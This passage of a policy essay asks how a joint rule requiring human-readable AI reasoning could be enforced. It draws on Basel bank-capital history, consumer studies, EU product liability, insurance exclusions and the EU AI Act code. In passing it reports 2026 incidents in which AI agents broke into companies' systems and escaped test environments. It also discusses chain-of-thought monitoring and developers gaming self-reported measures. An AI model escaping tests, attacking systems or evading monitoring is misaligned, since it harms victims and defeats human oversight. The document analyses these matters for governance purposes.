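Kapstein explained the accord mainly by a shared interest in stability. New kinds of finance had made national rules largely ineffective for global banks, so supervisors needed a common rule. The history before 1987 supports this explanation. Supervisors in several countries thought their banks had too little capital, and some had tried to raise it alone, but their banks lost business as a result. Shared interest also helps explain why so many countries outside the committee later adopted the rule voluntarily, though Quillin suggests that regulators also wanted to be seen enforcing it.

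Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, reject this view. They argue that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters angry about bank bailouts without putting American banks at a disadvantage, and that an international rule did this by shifting some of the cost to foreign competitors. Their best evidence is that the committee stayed deadlocked until the United States used its market power to remove the option of keeping the existing rules. If every member had expected to gain, the committee should have agreed without that pressure. The terms Japan obtained weigh somewhat against their argument. Japanese banks could count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings towards part of their capital, which made the rule cheap for them until Japanese share prices collapsed.

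The political scientist David Singer argues in *Capital Rules* (2004) that regulators seek international standards because of pressure from legislators. Legislators blame a regulator when banks fail and when banks lose business to foreigners. In normal times the regulator can balance the two complaints, but after a crisis it has to tighten the rules, which loses its banks business if foreign competition is strong. An international standard lets it tighten the rules without putting its own banks at a disadvantage. This theory fits the American timing well, since the debt crisis and the rise of Japanese banks happened at the same time. It explains less well why Japan gave in.

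Each of these explanations accounts for part of what happened, but the pressure from the United States and Britain matters most for AI. A shared fear had existed since 1974 without producing a capital rule. The two countries got one by making it worse to stay out than to join, much as a penalty does in the example with two developers.

### How banks met the ratio without becoming safer

The 1988 accord, now called Basel I, required capital of at least 8% of a bank's loans and other assets, after weighting them by risk. There were four weights:

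| Borrower | Risk weight | Capital for a $100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| Governments of OECD members (mostly rich countries) | 0% | None |
| Banks in OECD countries, and other governments | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Home buyers with a mortgage | 50% | $4 million |
| Everyone else | 100% | $8 million |

Herring notes that the essentials of the rules would fit on a postcard and that any numerate clerk could work out a bank's capital requirement. But a loan to a company with a triple-A credit rating required the same $8 million of capital as a loan of the same size to a heavily indebted start-up. Because the start-up paid more interest, banks had a reason to lend to it instead.

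Banks also learned to move their safest loans off the books. Suppose a bank has $100 million of company loans, half safe and half risky, and $8 million of capital. If it packages the safe half into securities and sells them, it needs only $4 million of capital to keep the same 8% ratio of capital to loans, but all its remaining loans are risky. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used this way came to more than a quarter of the total assets of the ten largest American banks.

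Basel II, agreed in 2004, was supposed to match capital to risk more closely. It let large banks estimate some risks with their own models. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England said the calculation for one large bank could involve more than 200 million steps, and he thought the resulting ratios might be "too complex to verify, too error-prone to be reliably robust".

Two later studies tested the banks' models. In 2013 the Basel Committee compared how 32 banks judged the same borrowers. Differences in judgement alone could move a bank's capital ratio up to two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark, although most banks were within one point. The committee also found that up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' overall risk weights came from real differences in what they owned. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that German banks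 using their own models underestimated how many borrowers would default, yet charged those borrowers higher interest. The banks seem to have known about risks that they left out of the figures they gave supervisors.

American investment banks had a similar opportunity from 2004, when the five largest came under Basel-style rules. According to Herring, they found that they had more capital than the rules required and quickly borrowed more against it. The economist Andrew Lo doubts that the rule change made much difference. One of the five, Lehman Brothers, reported a capital ratio of about 11% a few days before it went bankrupt in September 2008. Most American commercial banks were still under Basel I at the time, so the crisis is not evidence about Basel II alone.

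The committee followed with Basel III in 2010 and completed it in 2017. It raised the requirements and added two crude backstops. One is a minimum ratio of capital to total assets that largely ignores risk weights, so a bank can't satisfy it by relabelling its loans as safer. The other, the output floor, limits how far a bank's own models can lower its risk-weighted assets. If the standard formula gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion.

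Developers who report on their own models' legibility would have the same opportunity as the banks. A legibility agreement could copy the output floor by letting developers rely on their own tests only within limits set by a cruder measure, such as opaque serial depth.

### Enforcement by embarrassment

The Basel Committee checks twice a year whether its members have adopted the standards, and its reviewers publish assessments of each member's rules. Herring calls this a "name and shame" approach. The International Monetary Fund and World Bank also assess countries against the committee's principles, so governments have to justify their departures. These reviews have probably brought national practices closer together, but a large economy can keep its own rules despite the criticism. In 2014 the reviewers judged the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", partly because they set lower capital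 requirements for loans to small businesses. The EU kept those lower requirements and later extended them.

Regulators still feared moving first after they agreed on the final part of Basel III. *Basel rules risk fragmentation after key compromise*, an article published as the committee prepared to release that part, compared them to sprint cyclists who ride as slowly as they can because nobody wants to lead. Regulators have since behaved much that way. The EU applied most of the rules from January 2025, but that June it postponed the part on trading risk for a second time, to January 2027. Britain delayed its whole package until the same month to see what the United States would do, and later delayed the rules for banks' own trading models until 2028.

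American regulators, meanwhile, moved from proposing higher capital requirements to proposing lower ones. A 2023 proposal would have raised requirements by an estimated 16% for the banks it covered, and a 2024 version by 9% for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). In March 2026, after heavy opposition to the earlier plans, regulators proposed changes that would cut requirements for the largest banks by 4.8%, Roland (2026) reported in *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*. The three figures aren't strictly comparable because the last includes changes to stress tests and to the surcharge on very large banks.

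Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the proposals. In his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), he counted more than 20 material departures from Basel III that would weaken it. The proposal drops the output floor for trading risk and uses the standard formula as a ceiling. If a bank's own models showed a higher risk than the formula, the bank could use the formula's lower figure. Barr expects other countries to follow and warns of a "race to the bottom". He estimates that the largest banks would need $60 billion less capital once other recent changes are included. American Banker reported in *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* that a Federal Reserve official put the total reduction at $20 billion to $21 billion.

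The agencies argue that the package matches capital to risk more closely. Powell (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals by Chair Jerome H. Powell*, said that the rules introduced after 2008 had made banks much more resilient, but that regulators had learned more since then. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, explained that the March proposal set no date for banks to comply, which made it hard for their risk teams to get funding for the work. The Federal Reserve is due to vote on the final rules on 10 December 2026, according to Gayed (2026) in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*.

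These retreats are small compared with the rules that remain. After a 4.8% cut, a bank that needed $100 billion of capital would still need $95.2 billion. No large economy has returned to the situation before 1988, when a country could let its international banks hold as little capital as it liked. The Basel experience suggests that countries are more likely to weaken a joint rule than to abandon it, at least when they can weaken it a little at a time. A ban on latent reasoning might not weaken so gradually, because a developer that switches a model to latent reasoning gives up far more of the safeguard at once than a bank that trims its capital.

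### Which conditions hold for AI?

Five conditions helped the supervisors in 1988:

| Condition | Banks | Legible AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few key players | 12 countries had about 90% of international banking when the committee began | Holds for developers, which are few, though they are not all in friendly countries |
| Control of market access | New York and London | Holds in part |
| A measurable ratio | Capital divided by risk-weighted assets | Holds for a limit on design, but not for whether people understand a plan |
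| Existing supervisors | Every member already regulated bank capital | Mostly fails |
| A crisis first | Herstatt, then the debt crisis | Holds weakly |

It helped a good deal that only a small number of countries negotiated the Basel accords. Securities regulators have found it harder to agree, partly because their international body covers more than 115 jurisdictions with very different traditions. An AI agreement could start with the countries that host the leading developers and let others join later, as happened in banking.

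The threat of losing market access puts less pressure on AI developers than it did on banks. A bank shut out of New York lost much of its dollar business at once. Governments can refuse to buy opaque AI or to let companies sell it, and the United States can also restrict sales of advanced chips. But a developer that uses opaque AI for its own research benefits before it sells anything, and customers and regulators may see only the resulting model.

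Supervisors could use the capital ratio, though it was never a good measure of risk, because two people with the same accounts would get roughly the same answer. Even this was only partly true, since countries kept different accounting standards. Opaque serial depth is similarly crude, and developers could game it, but inspectors can calculate it. Asking whether engineers understand plan B is closer to asking a bank how risky its loans are. The Basel record is a reason to start with the crude number and to expect trouble once each party supplies its own judgement.

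Banks could also comply more easily than AI developers could. A bank that fell short of the 8% capital requirement could sell shares or lend less, and it had more than four years to do so. A developer can't make a similar adjustment to a finished model whose depth is too great.

The lack of AI supervisors may be the hardest gap to fill quickly. Central bank governors had been meeting in Basel for decades before the committee existed, so bank supervisors could use the same building and follow the same habit of confidential talks. They could put many early agreements into effect without new laws, and few voters had opinions about risk weights, which left the experts fairly free to settle them. AI has a few public testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, but most governments have no office with years of experience licensing AI developers, and AI gets more public attention than risk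 weights did.

Even experienced supervisors sometimes failed to oversee a whole bank. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which collapsed in 1991, kept anyone from examining all of it for most of its existence by hiring different auditors for its two main subsidiaries. The committee responded with a new rule. If a host country isn't satisfied that a foreign bank's home country properly supervises the whole bank, the host should act and may restrict or ban the bank. Under an AI agreement, a country could likewise restrict or ban a developer that kept its opaque models in a subsidiary elsewhere.

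As for the crisis, OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, but no government had to rescue an industry. Even a crisis may not be enough to bring about agreement. Herring draws on the economist Richard Cooper's history of public health, in which countries that all wanted to stop epidemics took nearly a century to cooperate because they disagreed about what quarantine and other measures would achieve. Bank supervisors, by contrast, all regarded capital as a crucial buffer. AI researchers still disagree about whether readable reasoning is essential to safety or whether tools for reading a model's internal activity will replace it.

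### Proposals to copy Basel

Several writers have used financial regulation as a model for governing AI. *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, proposes a "Geotechnology Stability Board" based on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. A collection on global AI governance published by Microsoft has chapters on the Basel institutions, nuclear inspectors and civil aviation. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, comes closer to the mechanism that worked in 1987. It proposes an international body that would certify countries' AI regulation. Members would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries and could withhold chips and other inputs from them.

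Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, applies risk weights to computing power, arguing that regulators can measure it, while judgements of what a model can do are subjective. Developers would need permits for their computing, and the weighting would reward safer work. This would be easier to inspect than a legibility rule, but the weights would have to be large. Suppose opaque AI needs two permits for each unit of computing and readable AI needs one. If opaque AI is ten times as efficient, the median guess in the IAPS survey, its developer can do the same work with a fifth of the permits. The permits would favour readable AI only if opaque AI needed more than ten per unit.

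A more literal copy of the Basel accords would require developers to hold capital against the danger of their models, and to hold more for models that people can't read. If an opaque model required a reserve of $10 billion, and holding it cost 5% a year after any interest earned, opacity would cost $500 million a year. A developer that gained less than that from opacity would keep its model readable without a ban. The reserve could also compensate victims. Capital can absorb a bank's losses because they are in money, but no reserve would cover a disaster on the scale that the strongest supporters of a legibility restriction fear. Somebody would also have to estimate the danger of each model, and if the developers did it, they would be in the same position as the German banks.

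Critics of Basel would have doubts about any of these schemes. A Cato Institute paper questions whether the 1988 accord made banking safer or competition fairer, and whether governments should have pursued fairer competition at all. Oatley objects that banks adapt to a rule quickly, while international rules change slowly because every change reopens the fight over whose banks will gain. German officials delayed one set of revisions to protect an advantage their banks had under the old accord.

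The delay would be worse for AI than for banking, because AI developers release new models every few months. The talks on Basel II took about five years, and the United States is only now voting on standards the committee completed in 2017. If a depth limit took five years to renegotiate, then for most of that time it would either block harmless designs or miss dangerous ones. Oatley proposes that governments agree only on broad objectives, write their own detailed rules and submit to international review. Each country could then update its rules in time, but it could also decide how much to give up, which is how the final part of Basel III came to differ between the United States and Europe. A small technical committee with the power to change the limit at short notice would be faster, if governments agreed beforehand to accept its decisions.

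## Do customers, courts and insurers reward explainable AI?

A developer would have less reason to break a joint rule if legible AI won it extra customers or helped it avoid trouble in court. In the two-developer example at *g* = 40, a reward of more than 10 would stop a developer from going opaque while its rival stayed legible. The reward would have to exceed 30, nearly a third of what the two developers are competing for, to keep it legible after the rival had gone opaque.

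### What customers mean by explainable

Customers who ask for explainable AI may want a reason for one decision, an audit trail, or a plan that somebody understood before the AI carried it out.

| What the customer wants | Example from a power grid | Can an opaque AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A reason for one decision | A household learns which overloaded line led the operator to cut its power | Often, because testers can change one input at a time and see what alters the result |
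| An audit trail | A log shows each instruction, its time and the version of the AI that gave it | Yes |
| A plan understood in advance | An engineer correctly predicts what the switching will do, then approves it | No |

A legibility restriction would require people to understand the plan. A company could sell plan B with a complete log and a short reason for every power cut, and the engineers still wouldn't know why the nineteen changes work together. Demand for reasons and logs may weaken demand for understanding, because a manager who has both may feel safe enough to approve a plan that nobody on the staff could explain.

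### What customers choose

People tend to say they want AI they can understand, but they choose accuracy over understanding. Nussberger and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 participants for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. Participants cared most about understanding an AI's decisions when the stakes were high and resources were scarce, but even then they put accuracy first if they couldn't have both.

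How much people value explanations also depends on the kind of decision. In 2021, Van der Veer and colleagues described two British citizens' juries. The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for hiring and criminal justice. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to contest the decision, whereas a stroke patient mostly wants the right diagnosis.

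These people were answering hypothetical questions, but organisations that use AI have made similar choices. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic, kept its workings secret. When Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The tool was fairly simple, so secrecy rather than complexity kept the hospitals from understanding it. Convenience probably influenced their choice too, since they already used Epic's medical records software.

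Financial firms also use AI that they only partly understand. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms reported partial understanding of the AI they used, and 34% reported complete understanding. Understanding was partial mainly because other companies had built the models.

American bank regulators have reduced the pressure on banks to understand their AI. Their 2011 guidance called for "effective challenge", in which informed people who hadn't built a model looked for its weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new guidance explicitly excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other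 AI models. Another regulator, the FDIC, said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Banks may still insist on understanding their AI because mistakes cost money, but this guidance gives them little extra reason to.

Government buyers have asked for documents about models more than for understandable plans. A July 2025 executive order on federal purchases of language models let vendors show openness by disclosing the models' instructions, specifications or test results. It told agencies to avoid demanding a model's internal numbers where practicable. Vendors competed hard on price that summer, with OpenAI and Anthropic each offering their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 and Google charging 47 cents.

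Grid operators may be more willing to pay for AI they can understand, because their own engineers are held accountable for blackouts. TenneT's use of the GridOptions tool is consistent with this, but one tool with eight users doesn't show what operators would do if a tool they couldn't understand saved them much more money.

Buyers also can't reward readable reasoning if they never see it. OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's raw chain of thought from customers, and people still bought access. A developer that fears competitors will copy its model's reasoning may have to hide it too, and rely on an auditor to assure customers that it is readable.

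### Microsoft's promise of control

Microsoft is the clearest case of a large company competing on human control. It wrote in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) that "people do not use technology they do not trust." Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, has since formed a team to build "humanist" superintelligence that is subordinate and controllable, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*.

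In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

A grid AI could obey all of this and still propose plan B. It would stop when told to, but the operator might not know when to stop it. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027, so no sales figures yet show whether customers will pay for such control.

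### A right to a reason

Some laws require an explanation whether or not a customer would pay for one. In the United States, a lender that turns someone down must give the main reasons if the applicant asks, and many lenders send them automatically. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can't say only that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau added in 2022 that a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving reasons. Lenders would owe these notices even without that guidance, because the duty is in the regulation.

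A lender can use an opaque model and still comply with this law. Suppose the model gives an applicant a score of 590 and the lender requires 620. The lender reruns the model with one fact changed at a time. Removing a missed payment raises the score to 640, a higher income raises it to 625, and a longer time at the same address raises it only to 595. The lender can name the missed payment and the income as its reasons for refusal, although nobody knows how the model combines hundreds of other facts. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

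European law requires more. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was actually good. She took the matter to the data protection authority, and it eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

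The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). If the explanation would reveal trade secrets, the company must give them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

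The words "actually applied" should rule out a plausible story that has little to do with the decision. But the court also suggested telling customers how different data would have changed the result, which a lender can work out by rerunning a model it doesn't understand. False explanations may also be hard to catch. The Austrian customer had reason to be suspicious because her score was good. If the company had refused someone with a poor score for an unrelated reason, that customer would probably have blamed the score.

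Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people harmed by certain high-risk AI a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the AI must provide them. Unlike the rule that the Austrian customer relied on, Article 86 covers cases where a person makes the final decision. BEUC (2026), a European consumer group, thinks the explanation should include the specific data used and how the AI reached the outcome. Companies may have less documentation to draw on at first because the EU has delayed the start dates of the Act's high-risk rules, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes.

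Article 86 also leaves out AI that helps run critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. A household that lost power because of plan B would have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Even where these rights apply, they begin after the decision, so they can't require anyone to understand a plan before an AI acts on it.

### Suing over a plan that nobody can explain

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which updates the law on product liability, puts more money at stake. It counts AI systems as products and applies to those that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defect even if it was careful, and can't escape this liability by contract. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or the public is entitled to expect.

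National parliaments have to write these rules into their own law, and Austria's government hadn't introduced a bill to do so by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Januschewsky argues that the directive matters more than the AI Act to small firms that build their own software.

An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claim is plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also require manufacturers to create new documents from the information they have and to present complicated evidence in an easily understood form.

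Some cases are so complex that the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the causal link or both, even with the disclosed evidence. The court must then presume what the claimant struggles to prove, if the claimant shows that it is likely. European Union lawmakers gave machine learning as an example of such complexity and specified that the claimant needn't explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption.

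Suppose a grid AI changes the settings at several substations, and one minute later a voltage surge burns down a house. The owner sues the AI's maker for €300,000. The maker blames lightning that struck a line 40 kilometres away just before the surge.

If the AI was carrying out plan B, nobody can say whether the nineteen changes steered the surge towards the house, and the simulation that scored the plan didn't cover lightning. The maker discloses everything it has, but the owner's expert still can't work out what happened. The expert can testify, though, that the street had been through dozens of storms without a surge, and that only the switching was new that evening. If the court accepts that a defect and a causal link are likely but excessively difficult to prove, it must presume them, and the maker then has to defend a plan it doesn't understand.

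If the AI was carrying out plan A, an engineer had written down beforehand which lines the plan would affect and what the voltages would be. The readings match, and the house isn't connected to any of those lines. The maker may win by arguing that the surge would have reached the house anyway.

Readable reasoning doesn't guarantee that result, because a court could decide that any system using machine learning is too complex for the owner to argue about. It mainly gives the AI's maker material for a response.

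The maker of an opaque AI may also have a defence. A manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge of the time, and a developer might argue that nobody could have discovered a defect in a plan no one can read. But the lawmakers wrote that a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Courts will have to decide how far the defence goes, and member states may remove it for particular kinds of product.

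The directive also leaves out most of what business customers worry about. It covers injury, private property and private data, but not lost money or property used only for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A grid operator that lost millions because of plan B would have to rely on its contract with the developer.

Even where the law does apply, using an opaque plan may add little to the maker's costs. Suppose the maker would lose 70% of cases like the house fire with plan B and 20% with plan A. Its expected cost per case would be €210,000 with plan B and €60,000 with plan A, a difference of €150,000. If plans like B earned the maker an extra €15 million a year, it would take 100 such fires a year to cancel the gain.

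A disaster could produce thousands of claims, but a company can't pay out more than it has. If 10,000 households each won €300,000, an AI company worth €1 billion would owe €3 billion and go bankrupt, leaving €2 billion unpaid. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives companies too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for catastrophic risks and for what their systems do.

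European politicians disagree about whether to go further. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new act in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. One Green member wants the new act to cover testing and development. That would matter for incidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which the AI escaped from a test.

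### When records help the other side

The maker of plan A won because of its records, but different records could have lost it the case. If the engineer had written, "This will weaken protection near Mill Street," and approved the plan anyway, the owner's lawyer would have needed little other evidence.

Michael Celone of MIT and colleagues think this risk makes companies record too little. They argue in their abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026), that a company has to find a failure's root cause to fix it, but that a written analysis gives plaintiffs evidence of a defective design. Companies therefore produce less of the knowledge that would make their systems safer, and their boards don't get the information they need.

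Whether keeping records pays for a developer depends on how courts rule without them. Suppose a developer faces 100 claims and its AI was at fault in 30. With full records, it loses about 30 cases. Without records, it would do better if courts found against it in only 20 cases and worse if they found against it in 60.

The EU directive encourages companies to keep records by penalizing refusals to disclose and by requiring courts to presume a defect when a product lacks legally required logging. American state laws make developers report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep (LaRoche 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). This gives American developers more freedom, which most benefits those whose AI is most often at fault.

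American companies still have a reason to record their precautions. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to document its safeguards thoroughly but discuss its failures by phone. That could protect the company in court but leave its engineers without a written record of the failures to learn from.

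An opaque model removes that choice, because it leaves no readable reasoning to keep. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinize. They begin with the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, as independent researchers later discovered, had also attacked the software service RubyGems in May. Google's Gemini escaped from an outside company's test environment and hacked several companies.

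Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack partly because they could read the models' reasoning. If a model that reasons in internal numbers rather than in text carried out a similar attack, its developer could truthfully say it didn't know why the model attacked. That answer may help the developer in countries where a victim has to prove that the company was careless, but it could hurt the developer in countries where courts presume a defect.

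A company may also be able to satisfy a court with an explanation written after the AI has acted. EU courts can ask for new documents, and an AI could write a fluent account of why plan B made sense. A prediction recorded before the AI acted can't have been written to fit the outcome, so a court that wanted to reward legibility could give it more weight, especially if the company had lodged a hash of it with a third party.

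### What insurers charge for

Companies often rely on insurers to pay claims like the house owner's, but insurers are limiting their exposure to AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers used to write policies that didn't mention AI. They now specify what they cover, and more often exclude AI than cover it.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms arising from generative AI, according to Carrier Management (2026). The insurer Berkley has an AI exclusion that it calls "absolute". The law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks many insurers may adopt the standard wording, but that cyber or property policies may still cover some losses, such as the failure of a logistics platform.

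The standard exclusion applies to generative AI, so a company using a language model loses the same cover whether the model explains every step or none. A company using a neural network only to flip switches on the power grid may keep its cover, even if nobody can understand how the network decides.

Insurers that charge for AI risk instead of excluding it would have more reason to care about explainability. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, expects some to cover AI risk for an extra premium, and Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) adds that customers may influence how widely the exclusions spread when they renew their policies. Suppose an insurer thinks a grid AI has a 2% chance each year of causing a €50 million loss, so it expects to pay €1 million a year. If good logs let it defeat false claims and recover money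 from whoever was at fault, cutting its expected payments by a fifth, it could lower the annual premium by €200,000.

That discount would reward an audit trail. To offer one for plans that people understand, the insurer would need evidence that such plans cause fewer losses. A few years without a disaster would be weak evidence that plan B is safer, because even if it had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, there would be a 95% chance of seeing none in five years. An insurer that relied on this record could end up charging least for the plans that a legibility restriction would forbid.

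## Can one large market's transparency rules spread to the others?

Customers, courts and insurers give developers only a weak reason to keep AI legible, but a government could require it, and a rule in one large market might be enough to affect the others. If developers had to make their AI legible to sell it in Europe, they might find it cheaper to sell the same AI everywhere. Rivals would then follow a common rule without having to trust one another or sign an agreement.

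The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can set rules for global business without other countries' cooperation. For example, the EU required a common charging socket for phones, and in 2023 Apple switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide instead of making a separate European model. But when another EU law forced Apple to accept rival app stores, it at first accepted them only in the EU. Changing a software setting by country costs much less than making two kinds of phone.

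### When EU rules spread

Companies may apply EU rules worldwide even if no other country has changed its law. Bradford calls this the de facto effect. In the de jure effect, other governments copy the rules. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect because exporters already following EU rules often lobby for the same rules at home, so that competitors that don't export face the same costs (Bradford, 2014, *Exporting Standards*).

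*The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) gives five conditions that must all hold for the effect to occur. The market must be so large that companies can't afford to leave it. The regulator must have the staff and expertise to enforce its rules. The rules must be strict, and they must apply to something that can't easily move elsewhere. Companies must also find it costly to follow different rules in different markets.

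The EU, with about 450 million consumers, is a large enough market to matter to most developers, but its capacity to regulate them is less certain. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the most capable models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the safety rules for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them. They still wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and they worried that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. The office would need to know about recurrent depth, for example, to ask a developer how many loops its model uses.

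A rule that AI plans be understandable to people would be stricter than anything other large markets require, but the EU would have to adopt it before it could spread. It would also cover only part of what developers do, because they would have to comply to sell to customers in Europe but could do their research anywhere.

### What EU law requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older ones comply. Every developer must document its models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

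The digital omnibus, a package of amendments, didn't postpone these duties, but it delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as safety functions in the electricity supply, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery will apply from August 2028.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code, whose safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek aren't on the list.

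Companies that don't sign the code of practice must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

### What the Code says about readable reasoning

A signatory must send the AI Office a report on each new model with systemic risk by the time it reaches the EU market, or up to 15 working days later if the office agrees. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, gives test results and describes the model's architecture in general terms, including how it differs from the company's other models. The company must usually update reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also keep a detailed description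 of each model's architecture in case the office asks for it.

The table quotes the passages on written reasoning from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

| Subject | The Code's words | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the AI Office | "if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans" | Give an example of a change that a company should report |
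| Safeguards | "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" | Give an example of a safeguard that a company may choose |
| Training data | "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" | Give an example of a bad tendency that a company may prevent by filtering data |
| Monitoring after release | "hidden chains-of-thought" | Give an example of something a company may monitor because outsiders can't see it |
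| Access for outside evaluators | "the chains-of-thought of the model version(s) in point (1), if available" | Require access to reasoning, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe |
| Quality of tests | "legible by evaluators" | Suggest readable reasoning as one way to show that a test is sound |

None of these passages sets a minimum standard of legibility. A company whose model becomes harder to read should tell the AI Office, but it can still sell the model. The words "if available" also exempt models that reason entirely in their internal numbers, because there is no chain of thought to share. Evaluators may get access to those numbers instead, but only "as appropriate".

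The Code could still stop an unreadable model indirectly. A company may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must state in its report what would undermine that judgement. Suppose a company argues that its grid AI is safe because monitors read its reasoning. If the next version reasons in a way they can't read, the company needs a new argument before release. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could decide that other evidence is good enough, as OpenAI did when it released Astra.

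Constantin pointed out that the Code turns the 2025 request for developers to report on monitorability into a filing with the AI Office. The drafters seem to have had cases like Astra in mind, since its written reasoning was less clear than its predecessor's.

These filings do little to help rivals check on each other, because the AI Office normally sees the full reports but companies have to publish only summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In principle, the AI Office could be the neutral inspector that a joint rule needs. It could announce whether each company was within a depth limit while keeping the designs secret. It would need a depth limit to enforce, and probably new legal authority to publish the results.

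### The first enforcement cases

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine companies for breaking the general-purpose rules. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore fine a company with sales of €30 billion up to €900 million for hiding a loss of legibility that it had a duty to report, but not for the loss itself.

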